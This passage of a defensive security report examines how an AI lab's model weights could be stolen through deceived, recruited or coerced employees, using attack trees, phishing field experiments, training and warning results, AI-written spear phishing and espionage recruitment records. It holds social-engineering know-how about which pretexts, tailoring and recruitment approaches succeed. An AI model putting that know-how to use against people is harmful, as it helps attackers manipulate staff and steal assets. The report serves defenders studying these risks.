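The resulting tree has two routes. In both, Charlie gets into the home by posing as someone Alice trusts and later withdraws the money. On one route he takes the card and the PIN, and on the other he takes only the card and extracts the PIN from it.

Ivanova and colleagues claim, as the makers of the 2002 attack graph tool did, that their method finds every attack the model allows and nothing else. The example shows how much the results depend on the model. Alice would probably let a real carer in without any pretence, so the tree contains an obstacle that may not exist. The tree also omits the route in which Charlie uses Alice's password for online transfers to send himself money, because the rule covers only cards. The researchers point out that a broader rule against obtaining customers' money would include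 this route. Likewise, if a lab's rule were "nobody may upload the weights", its tree would omit routes in which somebody carries them out on a drive.

The trees can also be hard to read, because the same trick played on the same person may appear in several places. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (Gadyatskaya, Mauw and colleagues, 2023) is about generating trees that are both clear and correct.

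Another limit, which Gadyatskaya (2015) observes in *How to Generate Security Cameras*, is that the only defences in the TREsPASS model are access rules, such as locks and passwords. An attacker can satisfy such a rule, by getting the key or persuading someone who has it, or can defeat the mechanism, by forcing the lock. The model finds ways to satisfy the rule but does not include ways to break the lock, and it cannot represent a security camera. Gadyatskaya proposes keeping a second model alongside the first, with the other defences linked to the places they protect. A lab would need something similar to represent staff training or an alarm on large file transfers.

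### Insiders who stay within their permissions

Access rules help little in analysing insiders whose jobs already permit most of what an attack needs. Kammüller and Probst use a real fraud to show that simple logic can help. For years, an employee of the District of Columbia's tax office had worked with colleagues to cash bogus real-estate tax refund cheques. Kammüller and Probst wrote the office's checking rule as a formula under which a cheque was acceptable if it came from the real-estate tax department, *or* was for less than $40,000, *or* had a supervisor's approval.

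They then supposed that a cheque was fake and asked what would make the formula true. Any one of the three conditions is enough. The first two match what the fraudsters did. The third, a supervisor who joins the fraud, had not happened, but the office was vulnerable to it. Written this way, the rule is an OR node for the attacker, and each exemption adds a branch. The same would be true of a lab's rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights except in emergencies or for small test files.

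The formula left out one of the fraudsters' methods, cashing the same cheque more than once. The researchers had represented the cashed cheques as a set, which can't contain the same item twice. The repetition became visible when they used a sequence instead. They knew to look for it because it was in the case record.

Ray and Poolsapassit (2005), in *Using Attack Trees to Identify Malicious Attacks from Authorized Insiders*, describe software that uses attack trees to monitor users. An earlier system required users to declare what they planned to do and raised an alarm when they did something else, so it missed attacks made up entirely of declared actions. Ray and Poolsapassit instead start with a tree of all known attacks on the system and, for each user, remove the branches that the user's job doesn't allow. If nothing is left, the job poses no known threat. Otherwise, the software tracks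 the user's progress through the remaining tree.

The software measures a user's progress against the least effort that the goal requires. A leaf counts as 0. An OR node takes the smallest value among its branches and adds 1, while an AND node adds up the values of its branches and then adds 1 for each branch. If a goal needs two sub-goals, and each takes one action from the start, the least effort is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The software divides the number of sub-goals the user has reached by this figure. When the result reaches a chosen level, the software starts logging more and prepares for an attack.

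The ratio measures only how far someone has progressed along an attack route, although Ray and Poolsapassit call it a probability of compromise. An engineer whose ordinary work includes three of the four steps would score 75% every day. The method also keeps a common tree for the whole staff, in case several people split an attack, but this tree will combine the actions of colleagues who are acting independently. It excludes attacks that use anything besides the computer system, which Ray and Poolsapassit consider much harder to prevent or detect. This exclusion leaves out the conversation in which an outsider recruits the employee. Franqueira and van Eck try to cover insiders' methods more widely, with four trees of attack strategies and a table that matches the strategies to defences.

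### A chance of being deceived is not a fixed number

Whether a person falls for a deception depends on the story, who seems to be asking and how busy the person is, whereas a lock's strength stays roughly the same from day to day. Probst and colleagues give this variation as a reason for handling social engineering through patterns, since the right pretext "depends heavily on the victim". Nobody therefore knows enough to assign an employee a single probability of being deceived.

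The modellers respond by relying less on exact numbers. Ivanova and colleagues allow a probability distribution in place of a single value, although they leave the calculation to others. Probst and colleagues say their navigator is meant to indicate what is possible or likely and how far a countermeasure would help, rather than predict exactly what will happen. The comparison with and without a countermeasure may hold even if the figures are wrong.

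A sensitivity analysis, which repeats a calculation with different inputs, can test this. Suppose an outsider must deceive an employee and then get the weights out of the lab. Using invented figures, the chance of deceiving the employee is between 5% and 40%, and the chance of then getting the weights out is 50%, so the attack succeeds between 2.5% and 20% of the time. Training that halves the chance of deception lowers that range to 1.25–10%. A limit on outgoing data that instead cuts the chance of getting the weights out to 5% lowers it to 0.25–2%. The limit is better wherever the true chance of deception lies in the range, so the lab can choose between the two without knowing how easily its staff are deceived. Training would have to prevent more than nine in ten deceptions to beat the limit.

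This doesn't work if the ranking of two controls changes within the plausible range. The analysis then shows only which number the lab needs to measure.

### Colleagues make the same mistakes

Colleagues have had the same training, use the same tools and trust the same people, so a story that convinces one may well convince another.

This can weaken a rule that requires two approvals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of two employees has a 10% chance of being deceived. If the chances are independent, both are deceived 1% of the time. Now suppose that nine stories in ten fool each employee only 5% of the time, while the tenth fits the lab's habits well enough to fool each of them 55% of the time. The average for each employee is still 10%, but the chance that both are deceived is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or about 3.3%, which is more than three times as high as in the independent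 case.

Socio-technical models capture part of this. Portunes includes trust between colleagues in its graph, so the search can find a route that starts with one employee and continues through another who trusts them. But Portunes attaches no probabilities, and a list of routes doesn't show that two people would fall for the same story. An analyst can add the common cause as a separate step beneath both employees, such as "the attacker has a story that fits the lab's procedures". The calculation then needs one of the exact methods for shared steps. The analyst still has to guess how often such a story exists, and should try several values.

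### Attackers who adapt and try again

In Schneier's example, the owner of a safe gives an employee a raise to make bribery more expensive, and the attacker switches to threats. A model that assigns each attack route a fixed frequency, as if attacks were accidents, can't represent that switch.

TREsPASS treats the problem as a two-move game. The defender chooses controls, and then the attacker, who knows the choice, picks the best remaining route. The defender should choose the controls that leave the attacker's best route as poor as possible, a principle known as minimax. The table gives an invented example in which the lab can afford only one control.

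| Control (all figures invented) | Success by deceiving an employee | Success by recruiting an employee | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Stronger logins | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Stricter vetting | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| Limit on outgoing data | 6% | 2% | 6% |

The limit on outgoing data is the better control overall, though it is slightly worse than stronger logins against deception. Stronger logins reduce deception's chance of success to 5%, but the attacker would then recruit someone instead and succeed 10% of the time. An analyst who assumed that the attacker would always use deception would overlook that switch and choose stronger logins.

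Not every attacker can switch so easily. After TREsPASS finds the routes, it adds profiles of the attacker's skill, resources and aims, so that an analyst can see which routes are realistic for an activist and which for a spy. The program otherwise assumes that the attacker knows the organization perfectly, including how to manipulate its staff. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and Probst and colleagues expect that an attacker who has to explore first will do less damage.

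Retries are harder to handle in a game with only two moves. An attempt that works 5% of the time (another invented figure) will succeed at least once in 20 independent tries about 64% of the time. In practice, the attacker may learn from each failure, or someone may report the third attempt and alert everyone else. Portunes, like MulVAL, ignores such setbacks, so it can't show the benefit of a quick report.

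### Routes that nobody thinks of

The University of Twente's description of TREsPASS starts from the problem that people can prevent only the attacks they can conceive, and says that modern attacks exceed "the limits of human imaginative capability". The project's remedy is to have software search a map of the organization for attacks, so the person who draws the map only has to know the organization. This does help with attacks that combine several facts. Each fact in the janitor example is ordinary, and it would be easy to overlook the attack they make possible together.

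As with the earlier attack graphs, a search can't find attacks that depend on facts missing from the map. Probst and colleagues describe an administrator at a cloud company who copied a customer's virtual machine by having it moved between two servers and recording the network traffic. A search would miss that attack if the map showed the two servers but not the network between them. Maps of social life are even more likely to have such gaps, because they draw heavily on interviews, and employees may not mention, or even notice, the shortcuts they take. People also supply the attack patterns, so a search will miss a new way of approaching an employee until somebody adds it.

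Attack trees drawn by hand vary significantly, which Sonderen (2019), in *A Manual for Attack Trees*, a master's thesis at the University of Twente, attributes to analysts' reliance on personal experience. Sonderen examined 60 published trees, averaging about 24 nodes, and wrote a manual based on their common structure. In tests, people who knew the system under study drew one tree with only basic knowledge of the method, then another using the manual. The manual improved the discovery of attacks and made the trees easier to understand. Since the manual always came second, practice may account for some of the gain, and a fuller tree isn't necessarily one that another analyst would agree with.

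Direct measurements of how far analysts' trees agree, or how well they predict later incidents, are hard to find. Dimkov and colleagues set out to compare two ways of planning attacks in 20 penetration tests, in which testers tried to obtain a digital asset through physical access and social engineering. Half of the teams planned with Portunes and half by brainstorming. The testers' models all had fewer than 50 nodes, Portunes searched each in under ten seconds, and the teams carried out some of the scenarios it produced. The paper appeared before the analysis was finished and doesn't report which teams did better. The summary of Dimkov's doctoral thesis, *Alignment of Organizational Security Policies* (2012), describes more than 30 penetration tests against laptops at two Dutch universities, but it also gives no result for Portunes against brainstorming.

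The tax fraud case comes closest to testing the logic against an incident record. Using the logic, the researchers derived two of the methods that the fraudsters had used and one that hadn't been tried, but they had to change the model to derive another that had been used. This is a single case, and the researchers knew how the fraud had worked before they wrote the formula. A stricter test would freeze an organization's tree and compare it with the incidents of the following years. A lab can start such a test with little effort by dating each version of its tree and recording, after every incident or near miss, whether the tree already included the route.

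## How often are people deceived, and what reduces it?

Researchers measure how easily people are deceived mainly by trying to deceive them, with their employer's permission. Most of these field experiments use phishing, in which a deceptive message asks the recipient to click a link, enter a password or open a file. Employees receive the message during their normal work and don't know which message is the test. Sommestad and Karlzén pooled the results of 48 papers on such experiments in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* and found that on average 21% of recipients did what the message asked.

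A figure of 21% beside "deceive an employee" in an attack tree would be a poor estimate for any particular attack. In one experiment, 0.3% of recipients fell for one story and 37% fell for another. Sommestad and Karlzén calculated that about 99% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than from chance.

### The story matters more than the reader

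UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, sent its staff a simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed how 19,789 employees responded to ten different emails. The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% for the least convincing email to 30.8% for the most convincing, although both were stock templates from a security company. Even two emails on similar themes had click rates that differed by a factor of four.

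Comparing one experiment with another can mislead, because both the recipients and the stories differ. In Sommestad and Karlzén's pooled figures, 36% of recipients fell for messages from apparent strangers, against 20% for messages from senders they should trust, which is hard to believe as a general rule. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable because only one condition changes. The table shows Sommestad and Karlzén's results for these comparisons. A relative risk of 2 means that people were twice as likely to fall for the message.

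| What changed | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A more successful story | 5.9 | 4.3–7.9 |
| An established persuasion tactic | 2.6 | 1.8–3.7 |
| A message adapted to the recipients | 1.5 | 1.1–2.0 |
| A riskier request, such as running a program | 0.9 | 0.3–2.5 |
| Earlier training | 0.4 | 0.1–1.3 |
| A browser that warns about phishing | 0.3 | 0.2–0.5 |

The first row exaggerates the effect of the story. Sommestad and Karlzén counted the more successful email in each pair as the riskier one after seeing the results, so the ratio could never fall below 1 and chance differences pushed it up. The interval for training includes 1, so these comparisons are consistent with training having no effect. The figure for browser warnings comes from only 55 people.

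Tailoring a message has a moderate effect. In the experiment behind *Spear phishing in organisations explained*, 593 employees got an email asking for personal information, and half of the emails had a personalised opening. The information was supplied by 19% of employees who got the general version and 29% of those who got the personalised one, an increase of about half, which matches the 1.5 in the table. A name at the top of an email is very light tailoring, though. In another experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén describe, 72% of people fell for an email that seemed to come from someone they knew, and 16% for one from a stranger.

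The persuasion tactics in the table come from research on advertising and social influence. They include appealing to authority, asking for a favour in return and suggesting that everyone else has already agreed. Results for particular tactics conflict, so a lab can't safely train its staff to look for only one. *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* covers nine simulated emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. Employees were more likely to click when an email contained signs of authority. But in an experiment that compared several tactics directly, authority worked less well than the others.

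Researchers have mostly studied which people are easy to fool, and have found little. Of the 140 statistical tests Sommestad and Karlzén collected, 116 concerned the recipient, and 67 of those showed no significant link. Personality traits, even a general tendency to trust others, mostly made no difference.

A person's job gives a little more information about how likely they are to be deceived. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees of a company that works in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Shop staff and others who spend the day in one specialised program were the most likely to click on phishing links. Office workers, including those in IT, did no better than team leaders who rarely used a computer. Men and women differed only because they tended to have different jobs.

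Researchers have studied workload and context much less. Only one of the 140 tests examined the recipient's situation, and it was about browser warnings. A heavy email load seems to both reduce and increase the risk of deception, since busy people leave more messages unanswered but look less carefully at the ones they open. Context clearly matters in the few studies that examine it. People found a message more believable when it matched something that had just happened to them at work, and then paid more attention to its plausible parts than to the signs of deception. An outsider who knows what a team is working on this week therefore has an advantage that a test with stock emails doesn't measure.

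### What training achieves

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show anyone who clicks a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid repeating it. Two large randomised experiments both found that this training did little good.

Lain and colleagues ran their experiment from July 2019 to October 2020. Each employee got eight simulated phishing emails, and the company randomly chose who would see a training page after a mistake. The page made employees slightly more likely to click. Those in the training group clicked on about 6.1% of the emails, compared with 5.2% in the other group. Reading the page was voluntary, so the experiment doesn't show what compulsory training would do. Lain and colleagues suspect that the page made people feel protected. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe.

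UC San Diego Health randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message. Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. That is a real effect in a sample of this size, but failure rates differed by 29 points between the most and least effective emails. An attacker's choice of story can therefore change the failure rate far more than the training did.

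One reason is that employees completed only 24% of the training sessions. Between 37% and 51%, depending on the type of page, ended as soon as they began. Employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email. They may have been more careful to begin with, but those who finished a page of plain text showed no such improvement, which counts against that explanation. The training also reaches only people who click, and many of the others click later. By the eighth month, 56% of the staff had failed at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

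The hospital's compulsory annual course did no better. Employees who had finished it in the past month failed about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. The comparison had no group that never took the course, so it can't show whether taking it at all makes a difference.

Other research is more favourable to training. *How effective are social engineering interventions?* (Bullee and Junger, 2020) combined 19 studies with 23,146 participants. Some interventions were highly effective and others had no effect. The best ones were intensive and narrowly focused. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* reports a larger average effect of 0.75 standard deviations. But 48 of its studies measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions, and only 33 measured behaviour, some by asking people what they had done.

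Ho and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between these results and their own. First, volunteers in a laboratory may spend 15 minutes on an exercise that an employee would close at once. Second, many workplace studies have no untrained group for comparison. If the later emails in such a study are less convincing, failures go down and researchers attribute the drop to the training. Of the 48 papers that Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed, only eight clearly had a control group.

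The content of training may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes a 2017 experiment with 355 university members, in which Jensen and colleagues compared ordinary training in rules for spotting phishing with mindfulness training, which encourages people to pause and think about a request. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely to fall for a phishing test than the rules group or the untrained group. This fits Bullee and Junger's advice to keep training narrow. At a lab, a few people with access to model weights could practise one habit, such as checking any unusual request through a second channel, instead of taking a general course.

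### Warnings and reports

Lain and colleagues also tested warnings at the top of emails, like those that email programs show when a message looks suspicious. Employees clicked on about 10% of the simulated emails without a warning, 3.6% of those with a short warning, and 3.3% of those with a longer warning that gave reasons. The difference between the two warnings was too small to be meaningful, but adding a warning had by far the largest effect in the experiment.

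The effect of the warnings may not carry over fully to a careful attack. The company put warnings on every simulated email for the groups that received them, whereas a real filter has to detect something odd before it adds one. A message written for one person, sent from an account that looks normal, might never trigger it. Employees may also have learned that a warning meant a test, because the company didn't add the new warnings to genuine emails that its filter flagged as suspicious.

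Employees can also protect each other by reporting suspicious emails. The company added a button for this, and people kept using it for all 15 months. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably come within five minutes. In the last five months of the study, the company found 252 real phishing campaigns through these reports. A second filter sorted the reports automatically, so the IT department had to check only one or two a day.

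This protection depends on the attacker contacting many people, so an outsider who approaches one employee at a time avoids most of it. Employees who used computers all day reported 22% of the simulated emails. If 20 such people get the same message and each independently has a 22% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is below 1%, compared with 78% if only one person gets it.

A single report is still more useful if it comes promptly, because the lab can then close the account before the outsider gets any further. In the control group, 6% of the employees who had entered a password or taken some other dangerous step noticed the mistake without help and reported the email immediately. Lain and colleagues also found that people who received thanks or confirmation for a correct report went on to report more.

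### By telephone and in person

Email is the easiest channel to test on thousands of people, but an outsider can also call or visit. Researchers at the University of Twente tested both calls and visits, with funding from TREsPASS, the project that developed the attack navigator.

In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four students call 48 university researchers and ask them to install a program from an unfamiliar website. Of the 26 people in the comparison group, 12 agreed (46%). Others had received a leaflet about telephone scams and a card holder printed with a reminder. Of these, 1 in 11 agreed when called a week later (9%), and 6 in 11 agreed when called two weeks later (55%).

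Taken at face value, the results suggest that the warning worked very well for a week and was useless after two. But with groups of 11, one more person giving in would have doubled the 9%. The researchers also counted anyone who didn't remember the leaflet as part of the comparison group. This undermines the random assignment, since people who remember a warning may be more careful to begin with. Other experiments also suggest that warnings fade. Ho and colleagues cite some in which the benefits of training disappeared after one month in one case and four or five months in others.

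In the other experiment, strangers visited 118 employees in their offices and asked for their electronic keys. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a summary by the researcher who ran the experiments, reports that 59% handed over a key, compared with 37% of those who had received information about such tricks. Half of the visitors also presented themselves as having authority, which made no significant difference.

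These experiments were small and took place at one university, where a friendly stranger with an odd request may seem less suspicious than at a company that guards secrets. But the people telephoned were researchers, so in some ways they resemble a lab's staff more than nurses or shop workers do. Their colleagues' predictions were also badly wrong. In a survey of academic researchers, nobody thought they would install software for an unknown caller, and only 3% said they would give a stranger their key. Analysts who map an organization from interviews therefore shouldn't base an attack tree on employees' predictions of how they would react to a deception.

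### Messages written by AI

Tailored messages used to take time to write, so an attacker had to choose between sending a generic email to many people and researching a few. Language models have largely removed that choice. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) traces this change. In 2018, Seymour and Tully showed that software could pick targets on social media and write posts for them, and between 30% and 66% of the targets clicked. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues automated both researching each target and writing the email. The click rate was 54%, about the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for conventional phishing emails. Two years earlier, analysts had treated an AI that matched human experts as an optimistic scenario, and had put the experts' click rate at 30%.

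The models of 2024 are now well out of date. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that a newer language model had written from public social media data. One group of readers rated these, and another rated real phishing emails from an archive. The AI-written emails seemed more realistic and less suspicious, even to readers with a moderate knowledge of phishing. Among the 35 AI-written emails, those with better personalisation and a more credible sender aroused less suspicion. Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten most suspicious emails and two of the ten least suspicious.

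The participants had been asked to judge emails, which is different from deciding whether to click on one during a busy day. The comparison also mixes the effect of tailoring with the effect of who wrote the email, because the archived emails weren't tailored to anyone. Emails tailored to the same standard by a person might have been just as convincing. The experiment therefore supports the view that low-effort tailoring makes phishing more convincing, but it doesn't show that the model writes better than a skilled human.

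That may not matter much to defenders. If every employee can now receive the tailored messages that only a few used to get, the higher success rates from past experiments with such messages are a better starting estimate than the average. Advice to look for spelling mistakes or awkward phrasing has also lost most of its value.

It is harder to estimate how often people are deceived by cloned voices, which imitate a particular person's speech. The callers in the Twente experiment were strangers using their own voices, and nearly half of the unwarned researchers did as they asked. A familiar voice would presumably persuade more people, as a familiar sender did by email, but neither experiment shows how many more. A lab can still prepare by no longer accepting a recognised voice as proof of identity when someone asks for access.

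### One mistake among many people

A phishing trial gives the chance that one person falls for one message, but an outsider usually needs only one success and can choose among many people. The chance of at least one success is 1 − *pⁿ*, as in Nevo's example of 50 employees, except that *p* is now the chance that a person isn't fooled. The figures in the table are invented.

| People the outsider can try | Chance for each person | Chance that at least one fails | Average number who fail |
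|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 98% | 4 |
| 200 | 1% | 87% | 2 |
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 0.2 |

If training halved each person's chance of being deceived, from 2% to 1%, it would do much better than in either of the large trials, but an outsider targeting 200 people would still succeed 87% of the time. Cutting the group to 20 lowers that figure to 33%, even if nobody becomes more careful. To get the same result by training all 200, the lab would have to reduce each person's chance from 2% to about 0.2%.

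Training is more useful once the group is small. If training halves each person's chance of being deceived, an outsider's chance of deceiving at least one of 20 people falls from 33% to 18%. The average number of compromised accounts also halves in a group of any size, which helps if each one takes time to investigate.

The 33% figure is correct only if the other 180 employees can no longer help an attacker reach the weights. Heat-ray's map of logins showed how easily that condition can be false, so the lab has to count everyone whose account leads to the weights, including those who reach them only through another person's machine.

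The calculation also assumes that staff make mistakes independently, but colleagues tend to make the same ones. Suppose that all 200 staff are alert half the time, when each has a 0.5% chance of being fooled, and all are distracted the other half, when each has a 3.5% chance. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of them is fooled falls from 98% to about 82%. Shared habits therefore help the lab when an attacker needs to fool only one person, but they weaken a rule that requires two approvals because both approvers are more likely to be fooled together.

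The trials suggest that the simple formula is roughly accurate for repeated attempts on the same people. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails. If that chance had applied equally to every person and every email, 37% of employees would have clicked at least once in eight emails. The actual figure was 32%, slightly lower because some people clicked several times and others had warnings. An attacker who keeps trying will therefore deceive a large share of the staff, unless someone reports the emails and that ends the campaign first.

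### From a single email to months of preparation

The numbers from these trials don't apply directly to a well-funded operation against a lab, and in some ways they are too high. Ho and colleagues counted any click as a failure, though many clicks would do no harm on a secure computer. Lain and colleagues counted employees who entered a password, but couldn't check whether the password was correct. Both sets of emails also had an advantage over real ones. The hospital told its email system to let the simulated messages through, but the system might have blocked the same messages from a criminal. A login method that gives a false site nothing to reuse also makes a stolen password much less useful, which is why Ho and colleagues suggest spending on hardware keys and password managers instead of training.

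The numbers are too low in other ways. The emails in the trial by Lain and colleagues imitated broad campaigns against a whole company. Nobody studied the recipients first, replied to their questions or spent weeks gaining their trust. Employers also limit how far a test may go. The company cancelled a ninth email, which imitated a request from its chief executive, because it caused too much confusion, which wouldn't concern an intelligence service. Lain and colleagues add that it's unclear whether their results apply to companies with highly specialised IT staff, such as software engineers.

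The comparisons between conditions are safer to use than the rates. The story probably matters at least as much when the attacker has had months to prepare it, and a short training page is unlikely to work better against a spy than against a stock email. But warnings and mass reporting probably help less as the attack targets fewer people.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026 gives some idea of what the trials leave out. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026), Binance found that the thieves had spent months gaining access to its systems. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, lists the interview, a tampered developer tool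 and an AI tool that Binance used internally as elements that came before the theft.

In an attack tree, these elements would sit under an AND node, and a phishing trial measures at most something like the first. Even that resemblance is weak, because a job interview gives a stranger a good reason to spend time with an engineer and gives the engineer a good reason to cooperate. The case doesn't provide a success rate either, because it is one attack that worked, described by the victim, and nobody outside the operation knows how many other engineers the hackers approached without success.

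False interviews and internal AI tools need different defences. A lab can counter false interviews by checking identities and warning its engineers. The danger from an internal AI tool depends on what the lab has connected to it, so training staff to spot false recruiters would not reduce it. A tool that can read files or run commands for many employees needs its own node in the attack tree, linked to everything it can reach.

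## What is known about employees who are recruited, coerced or planted?

Most of what researchers know about employees who knowingly help an outsider comes from the records of people the authorities caught. Researchers can send thousands of employees a test email, but they can hardly test who would agree to sell secrets. They can't use the records to estimate the chance that a particular employee will agree, because nobody knows how many people refused or got away with it. The records do contain useful detail on who started the contact and why the employee took part.

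The fullest public record is about espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study from the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, covers 209 Americans who spied or tried to. Courts convicted most of them. The others were not convicted, for example because they defected or died before trial, but there was clear evidence against them. The study draws on news reports, biographies and other published material.

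The definition of espionage has widened. Of those who began before 1990, about 95% committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, the passing of controlled national security information to a foreign government. Among those who began later, the share is 78%, and the other cases include leaks to the press, theft of trade secrets and breaches of export controls. One of the 209 is John Reece Roth, a physics professor who let graduate students from China and Iran work on export-controlled drone research after he was told that this was illegal. Cases like his differ greatly from classic espionage, so comparisons between periods need some care.

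### Who makes the first approach

| How the espionage began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| A foreign intelligence service recruited them | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| A friend recruited them | 7% | 12% | 12% |
| A relative recruited them | 3% | 4% | 5% |

In every period, more than half of the spies volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 57 of the 207 people whose route into espionage Herbig could establish.

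An attack tree for a lab therefore needs more than one branch under "recruit an employee". An outsider can approach the employee, a friend or relative can bring the employee in, or the employee can approach the outsider with an offer. An offer from the employee requires almost no preparation by the outsider. A lab that warns its staff only about strangers will miss such offers, and may also miss a request from a friend, which is harder to recognise as recruitment.

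However, volunteers are probably easier to catch than recruits, so the real share of recruits may be higher than the table shows. The FBI watches the entrances and tries to tap the telephones of embassies that a volunteer is likely to visit, but a professional recruiter would know to avoid an embassy. In the 1980s, when the share of volunteers was highest, the authorities stopped 39% of spies before they passed anything on, compared with 9% in the earlier period.

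Late discoveries also distort the figures. The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the first period to 18% in the last, which Herbig calls heartening, but some of that fall may disappear as more cases come to light. Someone who started in 2012 couldn't have reached five years by 2015, and someone who started in 2000 and was still undiscovered in 2015 isn't in the data.

Recruitment is less common in records of ordinary workplace crime. *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (Software Engineering Institute, 2019) summarizes records that the CERT National Insider Threat Center at Carnegie Mellon University keeps on about 1,100 insiders. The cases involve fraud, sabotage, misuse and theft of intellectual property in the United States, and most come from federal criminal courts. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders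 (14%), compared with 42% recruited by someone else in the espionage data. The gap isn't surprising, because an employee can commit fraud alone but a spy needs somebody to give the secrets to. Stealing model weights could resemble either crime. An employee might take the files for a foreign government, or take them first and look for a buyer later.

In the same collection, the Software Engineering Institute found that 128 insiders, or 11.5%, had worked with at least one other insider. Colleagues sometimes conspire, and an attack tree should include that possibility even where a rule requires two people to approve an action. The figure doesn't show how often such a rule would fail, because most of these people didn't need a partner to get past one.

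When an outsider makes the first approach, anyone who turns it down can report it. MITRE, a nonprofit American research organization, sent employees three increasingly direct mock recruiter messages, adapted from real ones used by foreign adversaries. The reporting rate was no more than 39%, according to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*. As with phishing emails, a lab is therefore much more likely to hear about an outsider who approaches several employees than about one who approaches only one.

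### Motives

Herbig assigns each of the 209 people one main motive, and others where the evidence supports them. The table is calculated from those counts.

| Motive | Main motive, all 209 people | Main motive, since 1990 | One of the motives, since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 49% | 37% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 25% | 36% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 13% | 15% | 30% |
| Ingratiation | 9% | 10% | 33% |
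| Coercion | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Thrills | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Recognition | 1% | 1% | 27% |

Divided loyalties means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States, and ingratiation means wanting to please or help someone. The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100 because two-thirds of the people who began since 1990 had several motives. (Herbig's own summary says that money was a motive for 28% of this group, but 28% is money's share of all the motives recorded, not the share of people who had it.)

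Money has become a less dominant motive for spying. Among people who began spying since 1990 and whose payment is known, 68% received nothing, often because the authorities caught them first. The rise in divided loyalties as a motive is partly due to the wider definition of espionage. Herbig also links it to easier travel and communication, which help people keep up ties abroad, and to the growing number of people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs.

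Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209, and all five began before 1980. This suggests threats are an uncommon way of recruiting Americans. It is weaker evidence about people whose relatives live within reach of the government that wants the secrets. The records also leave out anyone who received a threat and reported it instead of giving in.

All these labels depend on judgement. The coders didn't interview the spies, and Herbig warns that caught spies tend to describe their motives favourably. Motives can also change during the espionage. *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), discusses David Smith, a guard at the British embassy in Berlin who appears to have taken money from Russia. It observes that espionage often starts for reasons other than money, but that people get used to the income and continue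 for its sake after their anger or conviction has faded. So an employee with no money troubles may still be open to recruitment, and one who regrets having started may find it hard to stop.

### Two accounts of recruitment

The traditional list of reasons for spying is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the acronym's first appearance in print to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Herbig's categories fit the list fairly well, with divided loyalties under ideology and recognition under ego, though disgruntlement and the wish to please a friend fit less neatly.

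Randy Burkett thought the MICE list was out of date as a guide for CIA officers who recruit foreigners. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), he proposed replacing it with RASCLS, an acronym for six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion. People tend to return favours (reciprocation), defer to experts and officials (authority), want what seems rare (scarcity), act in line with what they have already agreed to (commitment and consistency), help people they like (liking), and do what others seem to be doing (social proof). Phishing experiments test several of the same principles.

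Unlike MICE, which covers what the employee wants or fears, RASCLS covers how one person influences another. An employer who thinks in terms of MICE looks for staff with debts, grievances or unusual beliefs. Burkett argued that recruiters should use what researchers had learned about influence since the early 1980s. If that works, someone with none of the obvious weaknesses could still agree to a series of requests, each only slightly larger than the last.

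One case in the PERSEREC study shows how the two accounts can overlap. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman in Louisiana, met James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, at their country club. Fondren was trying to start a consulting business, and Kuo suggested he write opinion papers for a contact in China. Kuo paid him $800 to $1,500 for each paper and invited him to China, where they played golf with the contact. Fondren wrote 30 papers between 1997 and 2008, some of which contained classified information. Herbig uses the case as an example of spying for money, but Fondren passed on secrets only after a friendship, a favour and a harmless-looking first request.

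A past case that fits some of the six principles isn't strong evidence for them, because an analyst could find one or two in almost any friendship. The principles also come largely from research on ordinary persuasion, such as selling and asking for favours, where the person who agrees doesn't risk prison. The useful part of Burkett's account for a defender is that recruitment can be gradual, so an employee may have several chances to report it before doing any damage.

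### Loyalty and false flags
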